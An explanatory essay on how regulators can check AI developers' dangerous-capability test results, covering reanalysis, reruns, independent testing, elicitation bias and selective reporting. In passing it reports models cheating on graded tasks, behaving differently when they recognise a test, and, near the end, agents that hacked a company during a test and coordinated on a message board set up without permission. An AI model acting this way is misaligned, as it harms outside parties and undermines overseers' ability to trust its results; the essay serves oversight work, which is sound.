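# Reanalyzing a developer's data or running independent tests: how regulators can check AI safety evidence

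## Two ways to check a developer's safety evidence

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They run most of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Outsiders who have to rely on those results can check them by reanalyzing the developer's data or by testing the model again. Reanalysis is usually cheaper, but new tests can reveal things that the data do not contain.

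Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model can do AI research on its own. The model attempts each of 100 tasks five times and succeeds in 230 of the 500 attempts, or 46%. The developer had set its threshold, the level of measured capability or risk at which a model needs extra safeguards or should not be released, at 50% in advance. It reports that the model falls below the threshold and sends the regulator a safety submission, the documents and data a developer gives an outside checker to support a claim that a model is safe enough. The outside checker could also be a public institute or an independent evaluator.

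These numbers are hypothetical, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, uses nearly the same case in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum suggests that when a developer reports that a model falls just below a threshold for autonomous AI research, it helps to have an outsider repeat the tests for that threshold.

Developers normally state in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). One example is helping people with basic technical skills create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test that directly without doing it, so the developer chooses tasks, and a score on those tasks (here 50%), to stand for the ability. A regulator who doubts the claim has to ask both how the developer got 46% and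 whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

### What a capability test consists of

Evaluators typically give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. There are many steps between asking a question and publishing a percentage, and someone has to make a choice at each one.

Checking a developer's evidence starts with identifying the model version that was tested. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers go through rounds of testing, fixing and more testing before they decide on a release. A score therefore applies only to one version on one date. Versions also differ in their safety training, and one that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers.

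The evaluator then selects tasks, which may be multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that a grader marks against a rubric, or long jobs at a computer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they select tasks. It is easy to measure the wrong thing. For example, questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Tasks can also leak into a model's training data, and then the score partly reflects memory.

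During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A language model by itself only produces text, so it can run an experiment only if the harness passes its commands to a computer and returns the results.

Elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. Under-elicitation, which is elicitation too weak to show what the model could do for a skilled user, can lower a score considerably. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

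The run records are the stored prompts, model outputs, tool calls, settings and scores from each test attempt, so the developer in the example should hold 500 sets of them. They matter more here than lab notes do in many other fields, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) includes general advice for researchers to share the intermediate results and outputs of nondeterministic steps that cannot be reproduced in principle.

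Scoring turns each run record into a pass, a fail or a number of points. Another language model often grades the records, since few organisations can pay people to read thousands of long transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check these automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The analysis comes last. It turns 500 scores into one percentage and the percentage into a claim about safety. The analyst decides whether to average over attempts, how to treat attempts that crashed, and how much uncertainty to report. Going from the percentage to the claim is the hardest step to defend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test's specific settings.

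### Four checks

An outside checker can step in at several points along this path. The earlier the point, the less the developer still controls.

The least demanding check is to recompute the result from the scored data, in this case a list of 500 passes and fails. This will catch arithmetic errors and attempts that the developer left out of the total. The regulator can also try other reasonable analyses. For example, the model might have succeeded in 46% of attempts but solved 61 of the 100 tasks at least once in five tries. The 61% figure, which is above the threshold, matters to someone who can try five times and recognise a success. This check doesn't require access to the model, but the regulator has to trust that the developer scored every attempt correctly.

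A regulator that does not want to do that can rescore the run records. It reads what the model did in each attempt, or has its own software read it, and decides afresh whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose the developer's grader failed 30 attempts in which the model finished the job but saved the result under the wrong file name. Counting those as successes raises the score to 260 out of 500, or 52%. Rescoring can also lower a score, because the grader may have counted cheating as success, which overstates the model's ability at the intended task. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI tools to search the transcripts of its own tests and find cases where models had cheated.

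Recomputing and rescoring are both forms of reanalysis, in which the regulator draws its own conclusions from data the developer generated. Even a careful regulator is limited to the 500 attempts the developer chose to make and the conditions it chose for them.

A rerun repeats the developer's own test with the same tasks, prompts, harness, elicitation and scoring rules to produce new data. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors sometimes rerun a whole set of tests, but more often pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They find implementation errors that appear when an outsider follows the written procedure, or find that the model is unusually sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

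A rerun can produce a different score by chance alone. If each attempt were an independent draw with a 46% chance of success, the standard error of the developer's score would be √(0.46 × 0.54 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Two honestly conducted runs of the same test would then differ by less than about six points 95% of the time. A rerun score of 51% would put the model on the other side of the threshold, but it would be no evidence that the developer had done anything wrong, and would show only that 500 attempts are too few to settle so close a case.

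Reruns also require much cooperation from the developer. The checker needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, which the Forum concedes is often difficult to achieve. Developers have promised little of this cooperation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% on third-party replication. In its framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. It does not explicitly commit to having anyone repeat its evaluations, except when its own Safety Advisory Group asks for this as part of a deeper assessment.

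In an independent test, an outside checker, such as a regulator, writes or selects the tasks, builds its own harness, runs the test and decides how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute works this way, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes designing and running evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks. Independent tests require time, computing power and scarce experts who know both AI testing and the field in question, such as virology or network security.

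Even when a regulator runs independent tests, the developer keeps some control because it supplies the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that involves non-public information. A regulator that can't verify which version of the model it received has to take the developer's word for it. Once a model is publicly released, outsiders can test it through the product without asking the developer, and most third-party assessments today rely on public products and information, according to the same paper. The developer still runs the model in these tests. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders can run the model on their own computers.

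A rerun falls between reanalysis and independent testing because it collects new data using the developer's design. I would not class it as either, because it can expose an invented number, a lucky one or a bug, but not a flaw in that design. If the developer's elicitation was too weak, a faithful rerun will be too weak in the same way, and the regulator will end up with two low scores and more confidence than it should have.

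In methodology review, experts criticize a developer's test design and methods without running the test. A reviewer might object that a hacking contest with planted flags measures puzzle-solving more than real attack skills, but will not discover a bug in the contest's code. Other reviewers examine whether the results support the developer's conclusion. When Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research replied that the company's safety reports do not demonstrate a low risk of loss of control. A regulator can agree with an objection of this kind while accepting every score in the report.

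An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. Such a person might carry out any of these checks. Whether a regulator may demand records or the model itself depends on its legal powers.

### Three vocabularies that do not match

People who write about outside checks have not settled on terms for them. The practices are also new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance and said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

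In a 2026 post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes fact generation, which means finding out something new about a model or company, from evidence analysis, which means working out what the available facts imply about risk. He counts dangerous-capability tests by the UK institute and by METR, an independent evaluator, as fact generation, along with CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is evidence analysis. Shlegeris thinks the two require such different skills that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both, and he finds it "pretty weird" that widely cited papers conflate them. He also suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest.

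The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation from robustness. Confirmation examines how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the conclusions follow. It includes methodology review and reruns, which the Forum calls replication testing. Robustness work applies different methods to the same safety question. In a third category, supplementation, outsiders provide the developer with expertise or labor, more to help with the work than to check it.

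The National Academies defined reproducibility and replicability for science in general, without AI tests in mind. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. In many cases, the National Academies expect reproduced results to agree near-perfectly, down to the last bit of the computer's output, but they treat replicability as a matter of degree.

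The table shows where the four checks fall in each vocabulary. The Forum explicitly addresses reruns, but most of the other placements are inferences from the definitions.

| Check | Shlegeris | Frontier Model Forum | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute from scored data | Evidence analysis | Confirmation | Reproducibility |
| Rescore the run records | Unclear: old attempts, new verdicts | Confirmation | Neither, if the scoring method changes |
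| Rerun the developer's test | Fact generation | Confirmation | Replicability |
| Run an independent test | Fact generation | Robustness | Replicability, if it addresses the same question |

The disagreement matters most for reruns. A rerun meets Shlegeris's criterion, which is whether anyone has produced new facts, but not the Forum's, which is whether anyone has used a new method. Both criteria are sensible, but neither quite addresses what a doubtful regulator needs to know, which is who controlled the test. The Forum even allows a developer's own staff to do robustness work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original assessment. However good their methods, a regulator could hardly call the result independent.

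The terms can also mislead in ordinary use. The Forum says replication testing confirms that results are "reproducible", but the National Academies would call those results replicable. When a developer announces that outsiders have confirmed its findings, it might mean that they made 500 new attempts, or that they read a document and found it convincing. Six AI companies made a similarly vague pledge in a document they signed with President Trump in September 2026. NPR reports that the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and either kind of check would satisfy that wording.

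Brundage and colleagues use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels instead of two categories, ordered largely by how far an auditor must rely on what the company provides. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which they do not think anyone can do yet. The levels are for audits of a whole company, so they do not correspond exactly to checks of a single test result, but those checks can be ordered by the same principle.

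### How much of the testing developers control

The best available count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The researchers traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68%, or about 353, were internal. A small number of outside evaluators were behind the rest. The same ones appeared across developers, and some took money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

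This is a rough measure of control. It covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts a quick automated benchmark the same as a study that took months. It could also understate developers' influence, since a developer may choose the model version and deadline for an outside evaluator.

The 68% figure also does not hold for every kind of AI evaluation. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) looked at subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They found that outsiders evaluated these more broadly and rigorously than developers, whose own reporting was sparse and often superficial. Even on these subjects, outsiders could not establish some facts, such as where training data came from, which only the developer can state with authority.

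For dangerous capabilities, a regulator will mostly start from the developer's own tests, and little about those tests is public. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, from both developers and outsiders, on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A regulator that has only the system card will often be unable to do even the lightest check, because the card gives the 46% but not the 500 scores behind it.

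## How control of the test biases the evidence

Even if the regulator gets every score and the run records, the developer has still decided what to test, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and which results to send. The regulator wants to know the true value, meaning how often a capable user of the released model would succeed at tasks that fairly represent the danger. The developer's choices can put the reported number far from the true value even if every figure is accurate.

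### Where bias enters

The developer first chooses what to test for and which version of the model to test. A model that can't attack a network alone may still help a novice do it, so a developer that tests only for attacks without human help can get a reassuring result for a dangerous model. The developer can also test an early version and release one that has had another month of training.

A test suite made up mostly of tasks that no model can finish gives every model a low score, even a model that could do something smaller but still harmful. Weak elicitation also lowers scores, and even a conscientious developer has to choose when to stop, because there is always another prompt to try.

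Recording can bias the results because records seldom go missing at random. Logging software that drops attempts over a size limit loses the longest ones, which may be those in which the model got furthest. In scoring, a strict grader fails work that a real attacker would use. In analysis, whoever calculates the score decides whether to count crashed attempts as failures or exclude them from the total. If 48 of 400 attempts succeed and 40 crash, the score is 12% with crashes counted as failures and 13.3% with them excluded.

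Finally, the developer chooses which results to report. Suppose it runs the same 400-task test five times on a model whose success rate on that test is 15%, and submits only the lowest score. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so the lowest of the five will be about two points too low on average. The regulator could read every submitted record and find nothing wrong.

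The whole path fits in one line:

reported score = true value + b(question and version) + b(design) + b(elicitation) + b(recording) + b(scoring) + b(analysis) + b(reporting) + sampling noise

Each b is in percentage points, and a negative b makes the model look less capable than it is. Adding them is a simplification, because the stages interact. If weak elicitation keeps the model from ever finishing a task, strict grading can't lower its score on that task any further. One way to separate the terms is to start from the reported score, correct the stages one at a time from last to first, and treat the size of each change as that stage's bias.

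The table marks which terms each of the four checks can remove.

| Source of error | Recompute | Rescore | Rerun | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and model version | No | No | Version only | Partly, since the developer supplies the model |
| Test design | No | No | No | Yes |
| Elicitation | No | No | No | Yes, if the checker tries hard enough |
| Recording | No | Partly: gaps may show | Yes | Yes |
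| Scoring | No | Yes | Slips, but not bad rules | Yes |
| Analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective reporting | Only if all scores are there | Only if all records are there | For the repeated test | Yes |
| Sampling noise | No | No | Smaller, if pooled | The checker has its own |

A "yes" means the checker can remove the developer's bias, but the checker may introduce its own. An outside checker with two weeks to test an unfamiliar model can also easily fail to elicit its full capabilities.

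None of the terms depends on the developer's motive. A developer that sets a small computing budget to get a low score will send the regulator the same number as one that sets the same budget to save money. Motive matters more when choosing a remedy, because penalties and whistleblowers may deter a developer from deleting runs but do little about a team that never thought to try a better prompt.

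Honest omissions don't cancel out either, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. A team that expects a low score will check the grader, the tasks and the logs if the score is high, but will probably accept a low score without those checks.

Whether a developer wants a high or low score depends on the audience. In marketing, a high score helps sell the model, so the developer has reason to improve the harness and allow many attempts. In a dangerous-capability submission, a low score can let it avoid extra safeguards or a delayed release. The same company may therefore test the same model more thoroughly for the launch announcement than for the regulator. It has less incentive to do this if it plans to apply its strongest safeguards whatever the score. If the model had ten attempts and custom tools on a coding benchmark, but one attempt and basic tools on a hacking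 test, the regulator can ask why without accusing the developer of misconduct.

### Three points out of fifteen

In an invented example, a developer tests its model on 400 hacking tasks and reports 48 successes, or 12%. The threshold is 20%. The regulator obtains the run records, rescores them, and finds 12 more successes that the grader missed, which raises the total to 60, or 15%.

The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11.5% to 18.5%. The regulator has found and corrected a real mistake, and the whole interval is still below 20%. At this point, the regulator might naturally approve the model and feel confident in the review process.

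Now suppose an outside checker gives the same model better tools, more attempts and a larger computing budget, and it succeeds at 108 of the 400 tasks, or 27%. The originally reported 12% was 15 points too low. Scoring accounted for 3 of those points, which reanalysis recovered, and elicitation accounted for the other 12. Ignoring noise and the other stages, the formula gives 12 = 27 − 12 − 3.

The regulator's interval of 11.5% to 18.5% is about right as an estimate of how much the score would vary if the developer ran the same test again in the same way, but it doesn't allow for a different way of running the test. If the developer used 4,000 tasks and the score were still 15%, the interval would shrink to about 13.9% to 16.1%, and a reader who took it for the uncertainty about the model's ability would be even more confident of the wrong answer.

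Even 27% may be too low, since somebody else might do better still. For a decision about a 20% threshold that doesn't matter much.

### Two models that produce the same data

Even a cleverer analyst could not have found the missing 12 points from the developer's reported score alone, because a weak model and a poorly elicited strong model can get the same score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's score is its true success rate multiplied by the share of its ability that the elicitation brings out. A fully elicited model with a true rate of 15% will then score 15%, and so will a model with a true rate of 27% if the elicitation brings out only five ninths of its ability.

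The probability of seeing 60 successes in 400 is then the same for both models. By Bayes' rule, a regulator's odds after seeing the data are its earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. That ratio is 1, so a regulator that thought the weak and strong models equally likely before reading the submission should still think so afterwards. This remains true even with 4 million tasks. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the true rate, because the data determine only the product of ability and elicitation.

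Run records contain much more than passes and failures, which is a good reason to read the transcripts. If they show the model running out of time in the middle of promising work, the strong model becomes the better guess. The argument applies only to data that both models would be equally likely to produce. But some missing elicitation leaves no trace in a transcript, which can't show what the model would have done after further training or with a tool it wasn't given. Even when transcripts raise a suspicion, the regulator still has to guess how far the test understated the model's ability.

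When the existing data fit two possibilities equally well, new data can help decide between them. A score of 27% on one well-elicited test is very hard to reconcile with a true rate of 15%. A low score would be less decisive, because the second checker might also not have tried hard enough. An independent test can therefore refute a claim of safety more easily than establish one.

### Persuasion with true figures

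The developer's number was wrong in the invented example, but a developer can also get the decision it wants using only correct numbers, even if the regulator understands exactly what the developer is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation but must by law report its full outcome, and the judge knows both his aim and how the investigation works. The same arithmetic applies to a developer and a regulator. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 models are safe and 700 are unsafe, and the regulator approves a model when the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. With no test, the regulator rejects all 1,000 models and is right about 700 of them.

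A perfect test would pass only the 300 safe models. The developer wants more approvals, so it picks a test that passes every safe model and some unsafe ones. If the test passes a share z of the unsafe models, a model that passes is safe with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7z). This probability is at least 50% when z is at most 3/7. At 3/7, the test passes 300 safe models and 300 unsafe ones, and the regulator approves all 600. The regulator is right about 300 of its approvals and all 400 of its rejections, for a total of 700 correct decisions, the same number as with no test.

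The regulator knew that half the passing models were unsafe, but approved them because its own rule required it to. The developer doubled its approvals from 300 to 600 by choosing how much the test would reveal.

A real test may pass or fail unsafe models according to the type of danger rather than at random. Suppose 400 of the 700 unsafe models are dangerous because they can hack, and the other 300 because they can help make a pathogen. A sound, honestly run test of hacking alone fails the 400 and passes every other model, which gives the developer its best possible result.

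This is the most the developer can gain, not a forecast. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender (here the developer) does at least as well in their setting as under any other way of communicating with the same receiver. They also assume that the sender can choose any test and that the receiver knows exactly how it behaves. Relaxing that last assumption can help the receiver. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who has to estimate how the prosecutor's signal behaves from a limited sample, and finds that a little uncertainty makes the prosecutor provide more information than in the original example. At exactly 3/7, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so a developer that fears a slight misjudgement has to leave a margin.

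The regulator can also raise its threshold for approval. Suppose it commits to approving only models with at least a 75% chance of being safe, although 50% would be enough to satisfy it. Out of 1,000 models, the developer's best test now passes 400, of which 100 are unsafe, so the regulator makes the right decision on 900. Kamenica and Gentzkow note the extreme version, in which the receiver (here, the regulator) commits to the worst outcome for the sender (the developer) unless it is certain, which forces full disclosure. No capability test gives certainty, so a regulator that tried this would reject every model. Even the 75% rule is hard to stick to, because the regulator will be tempted to approve a popular model with a 60% chance of being safe.

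A little extra evidence after a pass would help too, as Kamenica and Gentzkow say of the judge. Suppose the regulator has its own test, which catches a fifth of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. Applied to the 600 models that passed the developer's test, it catches 60 of the 300 unsafe ones, and the regulator is right 760 times instead of 700. But this works only if the developer didn't expect the second test. A developer that expects it can loosen its own test to pass 375 unsafe models instead of 300. The regulator then catches 75, approves 600 models as before, and is again right 700 times. With these numbers, an independent test that the developer anticipates has to catch more than four sevenths of unsafe models before the regulator gains anything. This is a strong argument for keeping the test's content private and for making the test better at catching unsafe models.

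All this depends on the regulator's decision changing abruptly at a threshold. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a continuous scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, and generally gains nothing from a partly informative one. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. For AI, the example suggests that a single pass mark for release gives developers more reason to design tests around that mark than a rule under which safeguards increase gradually with measured risk.

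### Choosing which results to send

A developer may choose a test that reveals little, or it may run a reasonable test many times and choose among the results. The second practice doesn't always hurt the regulator.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) asks whether an evaluator learns more from a random result or from the best of several. One of its examples is the *agrégation*, the French examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw a couple of subjects and pick the one that suits them. An examiner who knows this will expect a better performance than on a random subject and mark accordingly. The value of the evidence then depends on how well the chosen performance still separates good candidates from bad ones.

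Whether a selected score tells the regulator more or less than a random one depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose each score is the true value plus noise, and the regulator knows that the developer made ten runs and sent the lowest. Picking the lowest shifts the score down by a predictable amount, which the regulator can add back. It also changes how widely the score varies, which the regulator can't undo. With bell-shaped (normal) noise, the lowest of ten scores has a standard deviation about 0.59 times that of a single random score, so the regulator learns more from the selected run than from a random one. As the number of runs grows, the regulator's estimate gets closer to the true value, with no error in the limit.

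Noise with a long tail on the side the developer prefers has the opposite effect. With exponential noise whose tail points downwards, the lowest of ten scores varies about 1.24 times as much as a single score, so selection harms the regulator. The boundary between help and harm is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve from extreme value theory, because picking the extreme of several draws shifts it without changing its shape. Selection helps the regulator if the tail on the developer's side is thinner than the Gumbel's, in a sense the paper defines exactly, and harms the regulator if it is thicker.

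In a dangerous-capability submission, the lowest scores matter. A few runs may score very badly for unusual reasons, perhaps because a tool server failed halfway through. If so, and the developer submits its lowest run, the score mostly reflects the malfunction rather than the model's capability.

The reassuring result for normal noise also depends on the regulator knowing, or working out, how many runs there were. For the 400-task test with a 15% success rate, the lowest of two runs will be about one percentage point too low on average, and the lowest of 200 about five points too low. A regulator that doesn't know the number of runs cannot correct for this. The result also doesn't cover truncation, where the evaluator sees only results on one side of a cut-off. Di Tillio and colleagues show that truncation does harm even when the noise is normal.

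If the developer may send as many runs as it likes and the regulator knows how many exist, the developer tends to end up sending all of them, because the regulator assumes the worst about any that are missing. A complete log of runs, including abandoned ones, is therefore very useful to a regulator. But it helps only with selection among runs. If every run used the same weak elicitation, the 12 missing points from the invented example will be missing from all of them.

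Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, compared three ways a researcher can slant a medical or policy trial. A demanding evaluator is worse off when the researcher picks favourable subjects or reports only favourable outcomes. The same evaluator is better off when the researcher uses private knowledge of the subjects to decide who gets the treatment, because this can reduce the noise in the comparison between the groups. A lenient evaluator can benefit even from picked subjects, since a bad result is very convincing when the researcher chose the subjects to avoid it. Likewise, if a developer picks the tasks its model is worst at and the model still crosses the threshold, the regulator can be quite sure the model has a problem, though a result below the threshold would give little reassurance.

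One example of bias from selecting test subjects is a series of 111 trials of an American energy-saving programme, which Hunt Allcott analysed in 2015. The company behind the programme tended to start at sites where the programme worked best, and the effect declined at later sites. Although the trials covered more than 8 million people, they did not give a reliable estimate of the effect on the general population.

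### Whether the regulator can simply discount

A defender of reanalysis might argue that a competent regulator can correct for this bias. Knowing that developers prefer low scores on these tests, the regulator could raise the reported score by a suitable amount and base its decision on the corrected figure.

The one direct test suggests that people are not very good at this. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, had volunteers in Montreal play a simplified version of the 2017 model. A project consisted of two bins, each worth 50 points or nothing with equal probability. A "researcher" opened one bin for an "evaluator", who could then pay a fixed cost to receive the value of both. In some rounds the researcher peeked into one bin first, and the evaluator knew it. The researcher's sensible choice was to open that bin if it was valuable and the other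 if it was empty, which the volunteers did 84% of the time.

A valuable bin means that the project is worth 75 points on average if nobody has peeked, but only about 67 after a peek. An evaluator who has to give up 70 points to accept should therefore accept good news whenever nobody has peeked, and only then. Evaluators accepted it 51% of the time without a peek and 46% with one, or 65% and 46% when they faced a computer that always played the sensible strategy. They adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough. I would not rely heavily on this result, because each group had only 18 evaluators, they also turned down good news they should have accepted, and regulators employ statisticians, who may adjust better.

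Suppose, then, that the regulator discounts the developer's evidence perfectly, as it did in the prosecutor's example. There it knew that exactly half the passing models were unsafe, but this did not help it work out which ones.

The same thing happens with elicitation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator has seen stronger elicitation add an average of 8 points to the scores of models like this one, with a standard deviation of 5 points from model to model. It therefore raises the rescored 15% to 23%. Combining the uncertainty in this markup with the sampling error gives a standard deviation of √(5² + 1.8²), or about 5.3 points, and a 95% range of roughly 13% to 33%. The regulator no longer believes anything false, and its estimate of about a 70% chance that the model is above the 20% threshold may accurately reflect what it knows. But adding tasks would tell it little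 more about this particular model. Ten times as many would reduce the standard deviation only to about 5.0 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the markup.

The regulator also couldn't have taken the 8 points from the developer's submission. They have to come from cases in which somebody elicited a model weakly and then strongly and compared the scores. Discounting relies on these independent tests of other models, and the discount becomes inaccurate if the new model responds differently to better tools.

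A uniform markup also penalizes careful developers. If a developer has fully elicited its model's capabilities and the true value is 15%, the regulator will still treat it as 23%. The developer gains nothing from its careful elicitation and may eventually stop doing it. Di Tillio and colleagues find a similar problem in their 2017 model. In some cases, the researcher's ability to manipulate hurts the researcher too, because the evaluator stops accepting even good results. Both sides would then gain from procedures that credibly prevent manipulation. A developer whose model is truly weak might therefore want an outsider to test it.

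### Fixing the test plan in advance

Medical researchers counter selective analysis and reporting by registering a trial's design before they enrol any patients. An AI developer could likewise file a plan with the regulator before testing starts, specifying the model version, tasks, number of runs, scoring rules and analysis.

This would help a lot with the later terms in the formula. The developer could no longer run the test five times and submit the lowest score, or decide how to treat crashed attempts after seeing that one choice gives 12% and the other 13.3%. It would also be harder to abandon a test halfway because the early results looked bad. These gains take little effort, and I can't see a good reason for a regulator to go without them.

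However, the plan does not fix a test that was weak from the start. If it specifies one attempt per task and basic tools, the developer can follow it fully and still report 12% for a model that could reach 27%. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite registered clinical trials, and trial designs that drug companies submit in advance to the US Food and Drug Administration, as real cases that fit their assumptions especially well. Their prosecutor gets his 60% convictions because he can commit to an investigation before he knows what it will find. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, in this example, his gain from committing is tied to the investigation being partly random. If he could choose what to report after learning the truth, he would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore his reports. A binding plan therefore helps a developer who has chosen a weak test to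 its advantage, because it makes the resulting evidence more credible.

In the models of Di Tillio and colleagues, a researcher can slant a trial only by using what he knows before it starts. Drug companies know something about a drug before a large trial, but an AI developer may know far more about its model, because it can try out the test in an afternoon. If it has already run 20 small pilots, a test plan it files the next morning may look neutral but still reflect everything it learned from them. The regulator would also have to ask for the pilots, and could not easily tell whether it had received them all.

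Someone also has to check that people follow the plan. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, often using sealed envelopes so that doctors can't steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Kenneth Schulz found in 1995 that some investigators opened the envelopes early or held them up to the light. Di Tillio and colleagues report that measured treatment effects were about 40% larger in trials with poorly concealed assignment than in properly randomized ones. A registered plan alone would not have revealed this. With AI tests, an outside checker would at least need logs that the developer can't edit.

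A rigid plan can also get in the way of good elicitation, which is largely a matter of noticing what went wrong and trying something else. Evaluators who find a broken tool on the second day, for example, should fix it. It would be more sensible to set a minimum effort in advance, such as an amount of computing that the developer must use to try to raise the score, and to let the developer make changes as long as it reports each one. But a team that would rather not find a high score can still use a great deal of computing without finding one.

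Plans become more useful when the developer doesn't write all of them. A regulator could draw tasks at random from a large private pool after the developer has committed to a model version and a harness. The physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed a similar safeguard in the 17th century. To settle a quarrel over bloodletting, he suggested dividing several hundred poor patients between himself and his opponents by lot, so that neither side could pick the healthier ones. A random draw would remove the developer's choice of tasks, but the developer would still choose the harness and how much effort to put into it, so the 12 points lost to weak elicitation might not be recovered.

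## What reanalysis can find

A regulator that has only the developer's records can catch missing runs, wrong totals, bad grading and claims that go further than the data, but it can't recover what weak elicitation missed. A thorough reanalysis takes five steps.

| Step | What the regulator needs | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the model version and look for missing runs | A version identifier, and a list of runs from a separate source | Tests of the wrong version; deleted or unreported runs |
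| Recompute the headline figures | The score of every attempt, and the formula | Slips in arithmetic, copying and counting |
| Rescore a sample without seeing the original scores | Run records, the scoring rules, and readers who know the subject | Good work marked as failure; cheating marked as success |
| Vary the scoring rule, the exclusions and the treatment of failed runs | Records of every attempt, including excluded ones | A result that depends on one debatable choice |
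| Compare the result with the claim | The developer's full argument | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the result |

### Checking the runs and the scores

In the earlier example, a developer reported 230 successes in 500 attempts. To confirm which model made those attempts, the regulator needs an identifier that the developer recorded at the time. Ideally, this is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The model's name isn't enough, because different versions can share it. For example, when OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6 Sol for testing, it gave METR (2026) access to both the final version and a "railfree" one.

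The 500 records also can't show whether the developer made other attempts. To check this, the regulator needs a list made for another purpose, such as a cloud provider's bill. It can draw 100 entries at random from the bill and look for the matching records. If it finds all 100, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the entries lack a record, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. If the developer ran the whole test five times and submitted one run, about 80 of the 100 entries will have no match. A developer with its own data centres may have only internal logs, which are useful if the testing team can't edit them.

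Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) made a check of this kind in August 2026, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The month before, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The agents had coordinated through a message board they had set up without permission. The investigators sampled 100 of the board's messages and looked for the run that each one came from. They concluded that the agents whose records they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

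OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This search was less likely to find agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack, so the set would probably have overstated the share that took part. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the set, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

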